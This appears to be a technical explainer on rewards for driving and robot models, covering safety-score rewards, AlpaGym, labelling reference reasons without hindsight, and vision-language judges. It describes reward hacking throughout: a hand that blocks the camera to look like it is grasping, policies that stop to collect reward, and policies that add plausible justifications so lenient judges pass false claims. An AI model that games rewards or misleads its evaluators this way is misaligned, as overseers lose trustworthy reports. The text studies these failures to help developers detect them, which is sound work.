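Fixed sentences cannot distinguish a pedestrian standing on the pavement from one stepping off it. So when an object detector finds a person, a bicycle, a motorcycle or one of eight kinds of animal, a larger vision-language model writes a new sentence describing the danger in the last few frames. This sentence replaces the fixed negative description in a second comparison, this time with the front camera image. The detector triggers this step in about 11% of frames in quiet scenes and 66% in dense traffic.

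The combined result, rescaled to a safety score $R_{\text{norm}}$ between 0 and 1, sets a target speed:

$$v_{\text{desired}} = R_{\text{norm}}\,v_{\text{max}}, \qquad f_{\text{speed}} = \max\!\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{|v_{\text{actual}} - v_{\text{desired}}|}{v_{\text{max}}}\right)$$

If the maximum speed is 10 metres per second and the safety score is 0.3, the target speed is 3 metres per second. A car that keeps to the target gets a speed factor of 1, and one that continues at maximum speed gets 0.3. The reward is this factor multiplied by three others, for lane position, heading and steadiness. Huang and colleagues chose multiplication because, in a sum, high scores on other factors could offset unsafe behaviour.

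In tests in CARLA, a driving simulator, the average collision speed was 1.75 km/h, compared with 10.09 km/h for the strongest rival method that used a vision-language model. Collision rates also stayed low after the team removed the explicit penalty for crashing, so the policy had learned something from the descriptions of danger.

However, a policy could exploit this design by stopping wherever the judge sees danger and staying there. When the safety score is zero, the target speed is also zero, so a stationary car earns the full speed factor. In the experiments, an episode ends if the car remains stuck, which cuts off further reward. Huang and colleagues also prove that their static score ranks all traffic states consistently, which is true of any numerical score. The proof does not establish that safer states rank higher.

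### Task success for robots

For a robot arm, there is often no single path worth imitating, so developers can reward the outcome. *AlphaNIST*, a project on robotic assembly in simulation, gives the robot a binary reward for completing the task. Its policy learned twenty assembly tasks, with parts as small as 4 millimetres, without instructions on how to grasp or turn them. *AlphaNIST* argues that prescribing steps would rule out solutions that suit a two-finger gripper better than a human hand.

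A binary reward is hard to learn from early in training because the policy almost never earns it. Suppose a policy succeeds in 1% of attempts and trains with GRPO in groups of eight. All eight attempts fail with probability $0.99^8$, or about 92%, and a group with identical rewards provides no learning signal. *AlphaNIST* addresses this by starting many attempts from a nearly finished assembly. If the robot succeeds half of the time from there, fewer than 1% of groups of eight would have identical rewards.

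A success reward also doesn't depend on how the robot succeeded. Scraping a part across the board or swinging close to a person doesn't lower the reward unless the designer adds a penalty for it. Navigation can be measured just as simply, by whether the robot reached its goal. NVIDIA tests the robot version of Alpamayo 2 Edge this way in simulation, but its released recipe does not use the result for training.

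A simulator contains the exact position of every part, so a program can check success directly. On a physical robot, someone or something usually has to judge from video. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, developed a method for learning from such judgements. People watched pairs of clips, each a second or two long, and chose the better one. The researchers then fitted a reward model $\hat{r}$ so that

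$$P(\text{clip 1 preferred}) = \frac{e^{\hat{r}(1)}}{e^{\hat{r}(1)} + e^{\hat{r}(2)}}$$

where $\hat{r}(1)$ and $\hat{r}(2)$ are the total predicted rewards over each clip. This let people teach behaviour that is easy to recognise but hard to specify, such as a backflip by a simulated robot.

The method also produced a well-known failure. A simulated hand that was supposed to grasp a ball learned instead to place itself between the camera and the ball, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The evaluators had misjudged depth from a flat image, the reward model had learned their mistake, and the policy had learned the behaviour that the model scored highly. Training had rewarded movement that looked right, with no text involved. The researchers fixed this case by adding lines to the scene that made depth easier to judge. A score based on the ball's actual position would have shown that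 the hand was not grasping it.

Developers now often replace the human viewer with a vision-language model. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, tested such models on videos of real robots and found that none did well across all tasks. Robot datasets consist mostly of successes, so the team created examples of failure by pairing a successful video with a different instruction or cutting it short. They trained their own reward model on the resulting data. In reinforcement learning on a real robot, its rewards worked better than those from a general robotics model by Google DeepMind, but not as well as those from people.

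For this use, the most important error is scoring a failed task as a success. Suppose a robot succeeds in 5% of 1,000 attempts, and the judge recognises every success but also passes 10% of the failures. The judge then rewards 50 successes and 95 failures, so about two thirds of the rewarded attempts are failures. If the robot succeeds half the time, the same judge rewards 500 successes and 50 failures, and failures make up only 9% of the rewarded attempts. A judge that seems accurate on a balanced test can therefore mislead a policy badly at the start of training, when guidance matters most.

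The judge's false successes do more harm if they have something in common, such as a camera angle that hides the gap between gripper and object. Training reinforces whatever earns reward, so the policy learns to produce that view and the judge's error rate rises. Marking a real success as a failure mostly slows learning.

NVIDIA's GR00T Dreams recipe uses a vision-language judge earlier, before the robot's policy is trained. One model generates videos of robot movements, and another, Cosmos Reason 2, rates their physical plausibility so that developers can discard the bad ones. Because the policy does not train against this filter, it cannot directly learn to exploit the filter's weaknesses. But a video that only looks like a successful grasp can still end up in the training data.

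### Closed-loop training with AlpaGym

All the driving scores described so far can grade a single plan. NVIDIA introduced AlpaGym in mid-2026 to apply the reward to a whole drive in the AlpaSim simulator, so that small errors that build up over time also count. According to NVIDIA's *AlpaGym* code repository, the simulator sends the policy camera images, the car's motion and the route, and the policy returns a trajectory. The simulator then moves the car, and the exchange repeats. At the end of the drive, AlpaGym computes a reward and the trainer takes a GRPO step.

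The example reward in NVIDIA's tutorial is short:

$$r = \text{progress} - 10\,(\text{collision}) - 5\,(\text{off road}) - 0.01\,(\text{distance to reference})$$

The small last weight largely solves the problem of the cautious stop. If the distance is an average in metres, a vehicle that stops at the crossing loses 0.1 for departing from the expert, plus the reward for the progress it would have made, while one that hits the pedestrian loses 10.

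The large collision penalty creates a different incentive, to drive too little. Suppose that a completed drive earns one unit of progress, while a crash earns none and incurs a penalty of 10. With a crash probability of $p$, attempting the drive has an expected reward of $(1-p) - 10p$, which is positive only if $p$ is below 1/11. In a scene where the policy crashes more often than that, standing still scores better than trying. The tutorial presents the formula as a first version and advises developers to add terms for the failures they find in the simulator's videos.

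If the surrounding cars in a simulation only replay a recording, a car that brakes for a pedestrian may be hit from behind by one that cannot react. A penalty for any collision then discourages braking. NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* announced a learned traffic model for AlpaGym that makes other road users respond to the car.

The 48.9% gain for Alpamayo 2 Edge suggests that closed-loop training helps a great deal, but the evidence does not isolate the effect of the reward. *RoaD* (2025) raised a policy's driving score by 41% and cut collisions by 54% without reinforcement learning. It let the policy drive in simulation, then used those drives as examples for supervised fine-tuning. Some of the benefit of closed-loop training may therefore come from practice in the situations that the policy's own driving leads to, whatever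 the exact reward.

Results for Alpamayo 2 Super give little information about reward design. In 913 simulated scenes, NVIDIA measured an AlpaSim score, based on the distance driven between failures, of 1.50 ± 0.13. A version of Alpamayo 1.5 scored 1.37 ± 0.10, so the ranges overlap. On recorded scenes the two were almost level, with errors of 0.911 and 0.916 metres. Alpamayo 2 Super is also three times as large and uses cameras on all sides. NVIDIA trained it further with reinforcement learning, but the *Alpamayo 2 Super* (2026) model card does not list the terms of the reward.

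None of the four reward terms in AlpaGym's example concerns the text, but the reward can still change what the model writes. If the training step adjusts the probabilities of the words as well as the trajectory, a good drive makes everything written during it more likely, including false statements that had no effect on the path. For example, if the car stopped in time at a crossing with no cyclist, "slowing for the cyclist" would be reinforced as much as an accurate reason.

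AlpaJudge rewarded Alpamayo 2 Edge for its text, but NVIDIA credits the 48.9% gain to closed-loop training in AlpaGym and describes the judge's role separately. The figure is therefore not evidence that rewarding the reasons made the car drive better.

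## Preparing reference reasons

Many rewards for text compare the model's reason with a reference, an example reason that someone prepared for the same scene. Errors in the references cause errors in the reward. If the reference is "slowing for the cyclist" and the clip shows no cyclist, a model loses points for correctly leaving the cyclist out. Developers often use the same references for SFT, so the model may have learned to invent the cyclist before reinforcement learning begins.

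### Where references come from

The oldest references, such as those in BDD-X, come from people explaining recorded drives. Drivers could also explain their own trips afterwards, but they would be working from memory.

People write reasons too slowly for today's datasets, so developers now usually have a large vision-language model write them for recorded clips. The labelling model may receive material that the driving model will never have. *Reason or Recite* (2026) audits 44,040 machine-written annotations of traffic videos. One model had written captions and event descriptions, and another had turned these into questions and answers with reasoning. Much of the reasoning cites the captions or descriptions instead of the video, so a model that imitates it learns to cite text it does not have.

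A program can also write reference reasons by filling in templates. A simulator stores the position of every road user, so when the program produces "slowing for the pedestrian, 12 metres ahead", the pedestrian is certain to be there, although the cameras may not show them. If a rule-based program is driving the simulated car, it can also log the rule that triggered the braking, so the reference gives the real reason, which recordings of human drivers don't contain.

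### The Chain of Causation procedure

NVIDIA built the Chain of Causation dataset to train Alpamayo-R1. *Alpamayo-R1* criticises earlier driving datasets for vague advice such as "be cautious", for background details such as sunny weather, and for citing causes that appear only later in the video. Its procedure for human labellers works as follows:

1. **Select a clip.** Rules search 20-second recordings for 16 kinds of situation that involve a clear driving decision, such as stopping at a traffic light.
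2. **Mark the keyframe.** This is the moment of decision, usually about 0.5 seconds before the car's behaviour changes. If the car stops for a light that turns yellow or red after that point, the keyframe is the moment the light changes.
3. **List the causes.** Using only the two seconds before the keyframe, the labeller notes anything that could affect the decision, such as other road users, signs or the shape of the road.
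4. **Choose the decision.** The labeller now also watches the next six seconds and discards the clip if the driving was unsafe or illegal. Otherwise they pick the car's first decision after the keyframe from a closed list, with at most one of seven options for speed and one of eight for steering.
5. **Write the reason.** The text may cite only causes from step 3, plus the route or traffic rules where they apply.

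Some manoeuvres take longer to prepare, such as changing lanes when the vehicle must first wait for a gap. For these, the labeller marks a range of frames instead of a single moment.

Models such as GPT-5 label most of the data. Detectors select as keyframes the frames where the car's meta-action changes, for example from "maintain speed" to "gentle decelerate". The model receives the video at two frames per second and the car's path. Human labellers use software that separates past from future footage, but NVIDIA relies on prompting the model to take causes from the first two seconds.

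### How the future gets into a reason

Suppose a car is approaching a crossing at 10 metres per second, and a van is parked just before it. The labeller has eight seconds of video:

- **0 to 2 seconds:** The van hides the near kerb, and no pedestrian is visible. The keyframe is at 2 seconds.
- **2.5 seconds:** The driver starts to brake.
- **4 seconds:** A pedestrian walks out from behind the van.
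- **7 seconds:** The car stops short of the crossing.

A labeller who watches the whole clip before writing will probably put "slowing for the pedestrian at the crossing". This matches the movement and mentions a real person, but it is an error, called hindsight leakage, because the driver began braking 1.5 seconds before that person came into view.

Under NVIDIA's procedure, the labeller lists the causes before seeing the rest of the clip, and here the list contains the crossing and the van but no pedestrian. They should then choose "speed adaptation" and write something like "slow down for the crossing because a parked van hides the kerb". The rest of the clip may tempt them to choose "yield", but that decision needs a road user to yield to.

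SFT on the leaked version would teach the driving model to mention pedestrians it cannot see, because the model receives images only up to the keyframe. A reward based on the same reference would then give a lower score to the correct reason about the van.

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how much knowing the future distorts a model's reasons in *Deferred Exposure of Future Trajectories for Verifiable Reasoning in Autonomous Driving VLMs*. They gave a large model 100 scenes involving hard braking, stopping or sharp turns, and had it explain each one twice. The prompts were identical except that one included the car's recorded path over the next five seconds. Two annotators judged the reasons without knowing which prompt had produced them or what the car did next.

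| | Path hidden | Path shown |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons with a severe hallucination | 29% | 50% |
| Preferred when annotators compared the pair | 60.5% | 24% |

In one example, the model that had the path described a mandatory-turn sign that did not exist. Neither prompt asked for a justification of a known action, so having the path was enough to cause the problem. But 29% is still high, and hiding the path means the model may choose a different manoeuvre from the driver's, in which case its reason does not fit the recorded movement.

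Huang, Zhou and colleagues therefore have the model decide before showing it several candidate paths, one of which closely matches the driver's. A smaller model trained on answers produced in this order picked the matching path in 82.4% of test scenes, compared with 64.0% for one trained on answers written with the candidates visible from the start. The better model also learned to answer in two stages, so cleaner references may not explain the whole difference.

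*nuReasoning* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) openly uses the car's recorded future path to label 20,000 clips from Motional's recordings. The labelling prompt treats this path as correct. Where other evidence conflicts with the path, the model must interpret the scene in whatever way justifies it. For instance, if a car drives through a light that looks red, the model should assume that the car was allowed to go. The prompt also limits causes to past and present observations, which is hard to reconcile with the instruction to justify the path.

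Two experts review each label, one after the other, partly to catch such errors. Before correction, human reviewers agreed with 84.69% of the model's decision labels. Huang, Liu and colleagues call the results "future-grounded explanations" and say that these explanations do not recover what the driver intended.

### What NVIDIA checked

People verify about 10% of the Chain of Causation data. A second annotator checks every human-written label, and experienced auditors recheck 10–20% of them, choosing the share according to each annotator's record. Both checks use four rules:

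- **Causal coverage:** each decision must cite at least one cause from the list, or the labeller must mark the cause as unobserved.
- **Causal correctness:** the cause must explain the decision, without circular reasoning or missing conditions.
- **Proximate cause:** the immediate cause takes priority. A car that stops behind another at a red light is stopping for the car ahead.
- **Decision minimality:** if the decision does not change, the label is "None".

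For larger-scale evaluation, NVIDIA had GPT-5 answer true-or-false questions on 2,000 samples. The questions covered the decision, the presence of causes and whether the causes explained the decision. GPT-5's evaluations agreed with human ones 92% of the time. This figure measures the evaluator's reliability, not the share of labels that are correct.

On this test, the structured traces had a causal score 132.8% higher than the free-form ones, by NVIDIA's own measure. This is a relative increase, so it could mean a rise from 30% to 70% or from 40% to 93%. Since no score can exceed 100%, the free-form traces must have scored below about 43%. The comparison favours the structured format because the questions are about decisions and causes that the format requires labellers to state. GPT-5 was both labeller and evaluator, so it may have missed mistakes that it tends to make.

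*Alpamayo-R1* questions whether 100% agreement is a well-defined target, because causes in traffic can be ambiguous. Outsiders can examine only a small part of the data. *nuReasoning* counts 2,077 moments with public labels as of October 2026, while NVIDIA trained on 700,000 video segments.

### Roadworks

In July 2026, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *WorkDrive*, adapted the Chain of Causation procedure to roadworks. Vision-language models tend to explain driving by familiar things such as traffic lights, even where cones and barriers determine the path. To counter this, the team first runs separate vision models that detect objects in 45 roadwork categories and 11 general ones, estimate which are nearest and track them between frames. The labelling model receives the resulting list at every step:

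1. It chooses a speed decision and a steering decision from 28 categories, using six frames, three of which come after the keyframe.
2. It names the causes from the keyframe and the two frames before it.
3. It combines the decisions and causes into a sentence without any images, so that no new visual detail can change the explanation.
4. GPT-5.2 scores the result from 0 to 10, and the team discards anything below 8.

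The second step still uses some hindsight. The list marks an object as "on-path" if it lies within a corridor around the car's future path, which reveals to the labelling model where the car went. The label can also be misleading, because if the driver steered well clear of a barrier, the barrier may fall outside the corridor and be marked as peripheral even though it was the reason for steering.

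With GPT-5.2 as the labeller, adding the object list lowered the trajectory error after SFT from 11.37 to 11.01 pixels, about 3%. The collision rate rose from 10.74% to 11.49%, but after reinforcement learning with an agreement reward, the version with the list had the lower rate. To check the scoring, one annotator graded 100 labels, and the annotator's decisions on which to keep matched GPT-5.2's 92% of the time. NVIDIA's 92% measures something different, so the match between the two figures is a coincidence.

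### Reference reasoning for robot arms

*Guide, Think, Act* (2026) notes that raw robot demonstrations contain no explicit reasoning, and adds it automatically to about 306,000 trajectories. Zawalski and colleagues call human annotation the gold standard, but they had more than 2.5 million time steps to label, so they automated the labelling. Their pipeline describes the arm's movement over the next four time steps with one of 729 set phrases. The language model that wrote the explanations was therefore given the upcoming movement. Labelling the whole dataset took seven days.

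*ThinkingVLA* gives its labelling model the current image and a later one, and asks for the action that best explains the change. Both methods deliberately use hindsight. Hindsight probably does less harm here than in driving, because the text mostly states what the arm will do next, and the objects usually lie still and in full view. The next few frames are good evidence that an operator intended to grasp the bread.

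Hindsight is riskier when something unexpected happens. If a cup slips just after the operator slows the arm, a labeller who sees the later image could write "slowing because the cup is slipping". *OneTwoVLA* (2025) collects demonstrations of recovery from failure, and a cut-off like NVIDIA's would be useful there. The comparison by Huang, Zhou and colleagues covers only driving, so the size of the effect for robot arms is uncertain.

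Automatic labels for robots can also be noisy. *Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* (2026) presents a collection of 978,743 labelled trajectories and warns that object positions often jump between nearly identical frames, which gives the model inconsistent examples to imitate. It also tests each type of label separately on simulated tasks. The model succeeded 19.0% of the time without such labels. Movement phrases raised this by 4.1 percentage points, while written reasons alone lowered it by about one point. Accurate movement labels therefore appear to improve manipulation more than written reasons do, though the test did not measure whether the reasons were true.

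### Nobody recorded the real reason

A recording contains what the expert did and what the cameras captured, but not why the expert did it. *Self-Supervised Bootstrapping of Action-Predictive Embodied Reasoning* (Ganai, Luo and colleagues, 2026) makes this objection for robots, arguing that the reasoning behind an action is an unobserved variable and that no oracle can confirm that a thought led to a movement. In the clip with the van, the driver may have braked because of the hidden kerb, because they always slow at crossings, or because they planned to turn soon afterwards. A reference reason is therefore a plausible reconstruction, and a policy that gives one of the other explanations may lose points without being wrong.

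A reconstruction limited to earlier evidence still rules out many false reasons. The cut-off excludes the pedestrian, who appears later, and the closed list excludes any decision that does not match the braking. The driver could at least have had any of the reasons that remain. The references are therefore useful for teaching a model to write grounded reasons that agree with its movement. They can't show that the model's reasons are faithful, because even a perfect record of the driver's thoughts would not reveal why the model brakes.

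Ganai and colleagues choose between possible reasons by how well they predict the expert's action. A model that has both the context $C$ and the action $A$ proposes several reasons, and each reason $Z$ gets the weight

$$w(Z) = \frac{p(Z \mid C)\;p(A \mid C, Z)}{q(Z \mid C, A)}$$

The numerator of a reason's weight is the probability that the model proposes the reason without being given the action, multiplied by the probability of the action given that reason. The denominator is the probability that the model proposes the reason when given the action. Suppose these three values are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.2 for "the van hides the kerb", which gives a weight of 0.5, and 0.01, 0.9 and 0.3 for "a pedestrian is about to step out", which gives a weight of 0.03. The method picks one reason at random in proportion to the weights, so if these were the only two candidates, it would pick the van about 94%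 of the time.

Models trained on the selected reasons had 28% higher success in manipulation and 101% higher navigation scores for legged robots than models that reasoned about everything on a fixed list. In driving, the collision measure was 21% lower with the selected reasons. However, the initial reasons came from a model that had access to the expert's action, so the selected reasons may still contain some hindsight. The weights also favor reasons that predict the action, whether or not they are true, so a false reason such as "slowing for the cyclist" could be selected if it reliably predicted braking.

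## Grading the written reason

A reference reason becomes a reward only when a judge scores the policy's text against it. The judge's mistakes therefore affect training as directly as mistakes in the references.

### The judge in Alpamayo-R1

Alpamayo-R1's judge receives the camera images from the last moment before the decision, the reference reason and the reason that the policy has just written. It is a large reasoning model, meaning a language model that works through a problem in text before answering. *Alpamayo-R1* names DeepSeek-R1 and NVIDIA's own Cosmos-Reason as examples. The judge scores each reason from 0 to 5:

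| Score | What it means |
|---|---|
| 5 | The behaviour and the causes fully match the reference |
| 4 | The behaviour is correct and the causes mostly match |
| 3 | The behaviour is roughly correct, but the causes are incomplete or slightly wrong |
| 2 | The behaviour is partly wrong, or the causes largely fail to match |
| 1 | The behaviour is wrong or contradicts the reference |
| 0 | The text is unrelated to the reference or says the opposite |

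Under the published instructions, the judge scores only how well the written reason matches the reference. The instructions don't include checking the images for the pedestrian, which DeepSeek-R1, a text-only model, could not do. A judge that followed them literally would give full marks to a reason that repeated an error in the reference.

"Behaviour" in this rubric means the behaviour that the text describes. Suppose the reference is "slow down for the pedestrian at the crossing", and the policy produces two rollouts:

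| Text | What the car does | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "Slow down because a pedestrian is on the crossing" | Drives over the crossing at 10 metres per second | 5 |
| "Slow down for the crossing" | Stops short of the line | 3 |

The mean score is 4, so this score alone gives an advantage of +1 to the car that fails to brake and −1 to the car that stops. Rewording the rubric would not help, because the judge never receives the trajectory. Alpamayo-R1 uses separate reward terms for the movement and for its agreement with the text. Rewarding only the judge's score would train the car's writing but not its driving.

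NVIDIA argues that a general reasoning model may write poor driving reasons but can still grade them reliably, because checking is easier than writing. This is plausible when the model has a reference reason, since deciding whether two sentences name the same cause takes little driving knowledge. It is less plausible when the model must check a reason against facts in the images.

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, tested 14 multimodal judges, which grade text about an image. The judges were worse at checking answers than at producing them. On 70 easy questions, they answered correctly 93.2% of the time on average. Given a deliberately wrong answer to the same questions, they rejected it 84% of the time, and 77% of the time when a persuasive argument came with it.

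### Other ways to get a number

When NVIDIA used GPT-5 to check its reference reasons, it chose true-or-false questions over free-form grading to limit hallucination. Its training reward uses a single score all the same. A score of 3 could mean that the text leaves out the pedestrian or that it gets the cause slightly wrong. Separate questions would show which:

- Does the text choose to slow down?
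- Does it name the pedestrian?
- Does it mention anything that is absent from the images?

The reward could then be the share of questions with the right answer. The last question is important because a checklist based only on the reference would not penalize an invented cyclist in an otherwise correct sentence.

Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, had a judge give separate verdicts on four types of claim by DeepThinkVLA, a model that controls a robot arm. A single score would have hidden how much the model's accuracy varied between types. Its claims about which object was which were correct 94.4% of the time, but its claims about whether it was holding something were correct only 69.3% of the time, and its choices of action 68.8%.

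Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *OpenREAD*, grade answers to open questions about driving, such as why the car is slowing down, separately from the trajectory. Their judge, the language model Qwen3-8B, compares the policy's answer with a reference answer and receives no images. It returns a probability $p$ that the two match. The reward is

$$R_{\text{know}} = 0.9\,[\,p > 0.5\,] + 0.1\,s$$

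where the bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The similarity $s$ compares embeddings, which are vectors that represent the meaning of each text, and its purpose is to encourage concise answers phrased like the reference.

This small term can have a large effect. Once most answers pass, training mainly rewards wording that resembles the reference. Suppose four answers all pass, with similarities to the reference of 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7. Their rewards are 0.99, 0.98, 0.98 and 0.97. OpenREAD uses the original form of GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so the advantages are about +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. In a group with two right and two wrong answers of equal similarity, the advantages are only +1 and −1.

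Planning examples in OpenREAD have their own reward, which is lower the farther the path is from the expert's. A good answer to a question therefore cannot make up for a bad path. But the reasoning that accompanies a path only has to be in the right format, and the judge does not grade it.

Older text-similarity scores such as BLEU, METEOR and CIDEr mostly count the words or phrases that two texts share. If the reference is "slow down for the pedestrian at the crossing", the dangerous "speed up for the pedestrian at the crossing" shares six of its eight words with it, while the correct "yield to a person on the zebra" shares one of seven. *Alpamayo-R1* rejects these scores as a way to evaluate reasons because they capture only shallow similarity. Embeddings handle synonyms better, but can still place "the light is green" close to "the light is red".

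Human graders can recognise a valid reason that differs from the reference, and NVIDIA considers them effective when they have good guidance. But if a training run uses 10,000 scenes with eight rollouts each, spending 30 seconds on each reason takes about 667 hours. People are therefore more useful for checking an automatic judge than for supplying the reward directly.

### Feedback by correction

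A person who can tell what is wrong with a reason can also correct it. Zawalski and colleagues tested such corrections in 2024 on three tasks where their robot arm succeeded only 32% of the time. An operator could interrupt once per attempt with a remark such as "the cup is tall". ChatGPT then rewrote the arm's chain of reasoning to fit the remark, and the arm acted on the new chain for five steps.

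Zawalski and colleagues report that corrective remarks increased the arm's success by 48%. If that figure is in percentage points, as elsewhere in their paper, the success rate would be 80%. Two models without written reasoning benefited less when ChatGPT added the same kind of remark to their instructions. But the corrections did not change the arm's parameters, so it could make the same mistake on the next attempt.

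Later projects turned such guidance into training data. In *π0.5* (2025), from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, verbal instructions made up about 11% of the examples used to train mobile robots to choose the next step. Robots trained without them performed significantly worse. In *π0.7* (2026), a person talks the robot through an unfamiliar job, such as cooking a sweet potato in an air fryer. The instructions are then used to train a second policy to choose each step. On five tasks, the robot did about as well with this policy as with live coaching.

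In *CoachSI*, Tao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replaced the human coach with a vision-language model that names the next step while a robot works in a simulated kitchen. They then trained the robot on the attempts that succeeded. Its success rate without a coach rose from 47.4% to 56.8% when the coach had used only camera images, and to 59.3% when it had used a description of the simulator's state. Training on the same amount of human demonstration data gave 49.4%.

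Leaving the coach in place without further training lowered success to 41.9%. The image-only coach corrected 28.7% of the attempts that would otherwise have failed, so coaching must also have caused many to fail that would have succeeded. Discarding failed attempts kept much of the bad advice out of training. Corrections need a check like this because the correcting model also makes mistakes. *GTR* (2025) trained an agent on thoughts corrected by another model, which sometimes hallucinated and approved thoughts that did not match the agent's actions.

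The robots in these projects learned what to do next but not why. *Learning from Mistakes* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest work on cars, although its corrector is a rule-based driver with full access to the simulator. This driver takes over when the model is about to fail, and the label changes from, for example, "decelerate" to "stop now to avoid a collision". The second before the takeover is labeled with similar warnings, but it has no expert movement to imitate, so the model is trained only on the text for that second.

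These earlier warnings raised the average time to collision from 7.53 to 7.99 seconds, though the success rate hardly changed. Rewriting the labels for the takeover itself had almost no effect on the time to collision. The early warnings risk hindsight leakage, because writing them requires knowing what happened next.

Correcting a reason helps only if the machine acts on the correction. Karnik and colleagues steered two models towards correct reasons while the models were writing them. On the most difficult simulated drives, Alpamayo 1.5's collision rate fell from 15.3% to 10.7%. The share of DeepThinkVLA's claims about its grip that were correct rose from 69.3% to 90.2%, but its task success rate stayed between 78% and 79%.

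*Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) found a much larger effect when the robot's instruction was wrong. Giving the robot the reasoning it would have written for the right instruction recovered 47.8 percentage points of lost success. An edit to the reasoning may therefore matter most when it contains information the robot cannot get from its cameras or instruction.

### What misleads a judge

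Cai and colleagues measured the effect of plausible text by keeping the image, question and answer fixed and changing only the explanation. The judges had no reference answer.

| | No explanation | Plain justification | Step-by-step reasoning | Deliberate persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 42.4% | 29.7% | 28.6% | 29.9% |
| Correct answers rejected | 23.3% | 12.6% | 11.7% | 12.6% |

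On average, explanations made the judges more lenient but did not clearly change their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the added leniency.

This leniency would cancel out within a GRPO group only if it applied equally to every text, and rollouts differ in how well they argue. A wrong answer passed 57.6% of the time alone and 70.3% of the time with a plain justification, so the policy could earn more reward by adding a justification to a false claim. The effect was larger when the answer and explanation formed a single text, as they do in most reasoning traces.

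Cai and colleagues tried 41 persuasion techniques and found no correlation between how rhetorical the text was and how much it misled the judges. Specific support for the answer appears to sway them instead. Generic filler made the judges slightly stricter, and an explanation written for a different image made them much stricter. Telling a judge to ignore forceful language is therefore unlikely to keep it from being misled.

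Judges that grade text alone are known to prefer longer answers. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) reports the closest finding for judges that also receive images, an "informativeness bias" that leads them to favour more informative answers even when the image contradicts them. This differs slightly from a preference for length, since a long answer can contain little information.

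Judges also miss visual facts. According to *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), this happens because a judge may misread the image, or may read it correctly and still fail to penalise text that contradicts it. Better vision would fix only the misreading. In *MM-JudgeBias*, Lee, Park and Im (2026) tested 26 models and found that many neglected important visual or textual evidence and changed their scores after irrelevant alterations.

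Cai and colleagues used medical images, charts and general photographs, so the effect could be larger or smaller for driving and robot reasons. Developers can look for such errors by comparing high-scoring reasons with the machine's logs:

| Judge's error | In a driving log | In a robot log |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers fuller text | Reasons mention ever more signs and parked cars, but the paths stay the same | The text lists every object on the table before an unchanged grasp |
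| Accepts fluent, plausible text | "Slowing for the cyclist" scores well, but the object tracker has no cyclist | "The mug is in the gripper" scores well, but the fingers have closed completely |
| Accepts confident text | "The light is green" scores well while a lorry hides the light | "The drawer is empty" scores well while the arm blocks the view |
| Misses a visual fact | A reason about a van "ahead" scores well, but the van is in the next lane | "Holding the pot" scores well, but the gripper is above it |

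### Setting up a judge

The judge should not see images from after the decision, for the same reason that human labellers should not. But images from a single moment cannot show whether a pedestrian is stepping off the kerb or standing at its edge. Alpamayo-R1's judge and Karnik and colleagues' driving judge both have this limitation. Karnik and colleagues instruct theirs not to accept claims about motion unless the geometry makes them unmistakable, and they warn it that judges get lane assignment wrong more often than anything else. Supplying the full two seconds of video would help with motion but would take more compute.

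A reference answer helps a judge with weak vision, but it can also lead the judge to mark down valid reasons that differ from it. One compromise is to check the chosen manoeuvre against the reference and the stated causes against the images.

It also helps if the judge works out what is in the scene before it assesses the reason, as Karnik and colleagues require. In Cai and colleagues' tests, making judges answer the question themselves first increased their rejection of wrong answers by 13% relative to judging with explanations alone. Telling them to be conservative increased it by 25%, but the effect varied widely between models, raising one's rejection rate by 22.7 percentage points and lowering another's by 1.0. Developers therefore need to test this instruction on the judge they plan to use.

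Karnik and colleagues also let the judge answer "unclear", and they discard those cases. In GRPO, a developer could instead give an unclear reason the average score of the rest of its group, so that its advantage is zero.

To calibrate the judge, people should grade a sample of the policy's reasons using the same images as the judge. The developer should then calculate agreement separately for the reasons people accept and those they reject. If 900 of 1,000 reasons are good, a judge that passes everything agrees with people 90% of the time and catches no errors. NVIDIA's figure of 92% agreement between GPT-5 and people does not include this breakdown. The developer should also repeat the comparison during training, because the policy's writing changes and may drift towards text that the judge grades badly.

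Using several judges helps if they make different mistakes. Suppose two judges each pass 70% of wrong but plausible reasons. Both will pass the same wrong reason 49% of the time if their errors are independent, but 70% of the time if they make the same errors. In Cai and colleagues' tests, explanations made 12 of the 14 judges more lenient, so a second language model may add little protection. An object tracker or a record of the gripper's width is a better second check, because eloquent text cannot influence it. A second judge is most useful where the first judge's score is close to the pass mark or conflicts with the log.

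The final evaluation needs a different judge from the one used in training, because the training judge would count text that exploits its errors as an improvement. Karnik and colleagues trained their steering model on verdicts from a vision-language model and measured reasoning correctness with Claude Opus 5. Under Claude Opus 5, the share of correct reasons from Alpamayo 1.5 rose from 75.9% to 90.0%. When GPT-5.6 Sol judged a random subset of 100 scenes, the share rose from 67.8% to 79.5%. Both judges found an improvement. The second found about twice as many remaining errors, though the smaller sample may explain part of the difference.

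NVIDIA reports that reinforcement learning improved Alpamayo-R1's reasoning quality by 45%, but a large reasoning model graded that quality, and the same kind of model supplied the reward. The evidence would be stronger if the judge came from a different model family, used a different prompt and had not helped write the references, especially if people also graded a sample of the same reasons.

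## Rewarding agreement between reason and movement

Alpamayo-R1's judge grades only the text, so a separate agreement reward scores how well the machine's movement matches the action described in its stated reason. A short program can compute the simplest version of this reward without a judge.

### Rule-based agreement in Alpamayo-R1

*Alpamayo-R1* describes a check with four steps for each rollout:

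1. A program converts the planned trajectory into a sequence of meta-actions. There are seven for speed, such as "gentle decelerate" and "stop", and seven for steering, such as "steer left" and "go straight".
2. A parser extracts the intended behaviour from the text.
3. Fixed rules compare the intention with the meta-actions, once for speed and once for steering.
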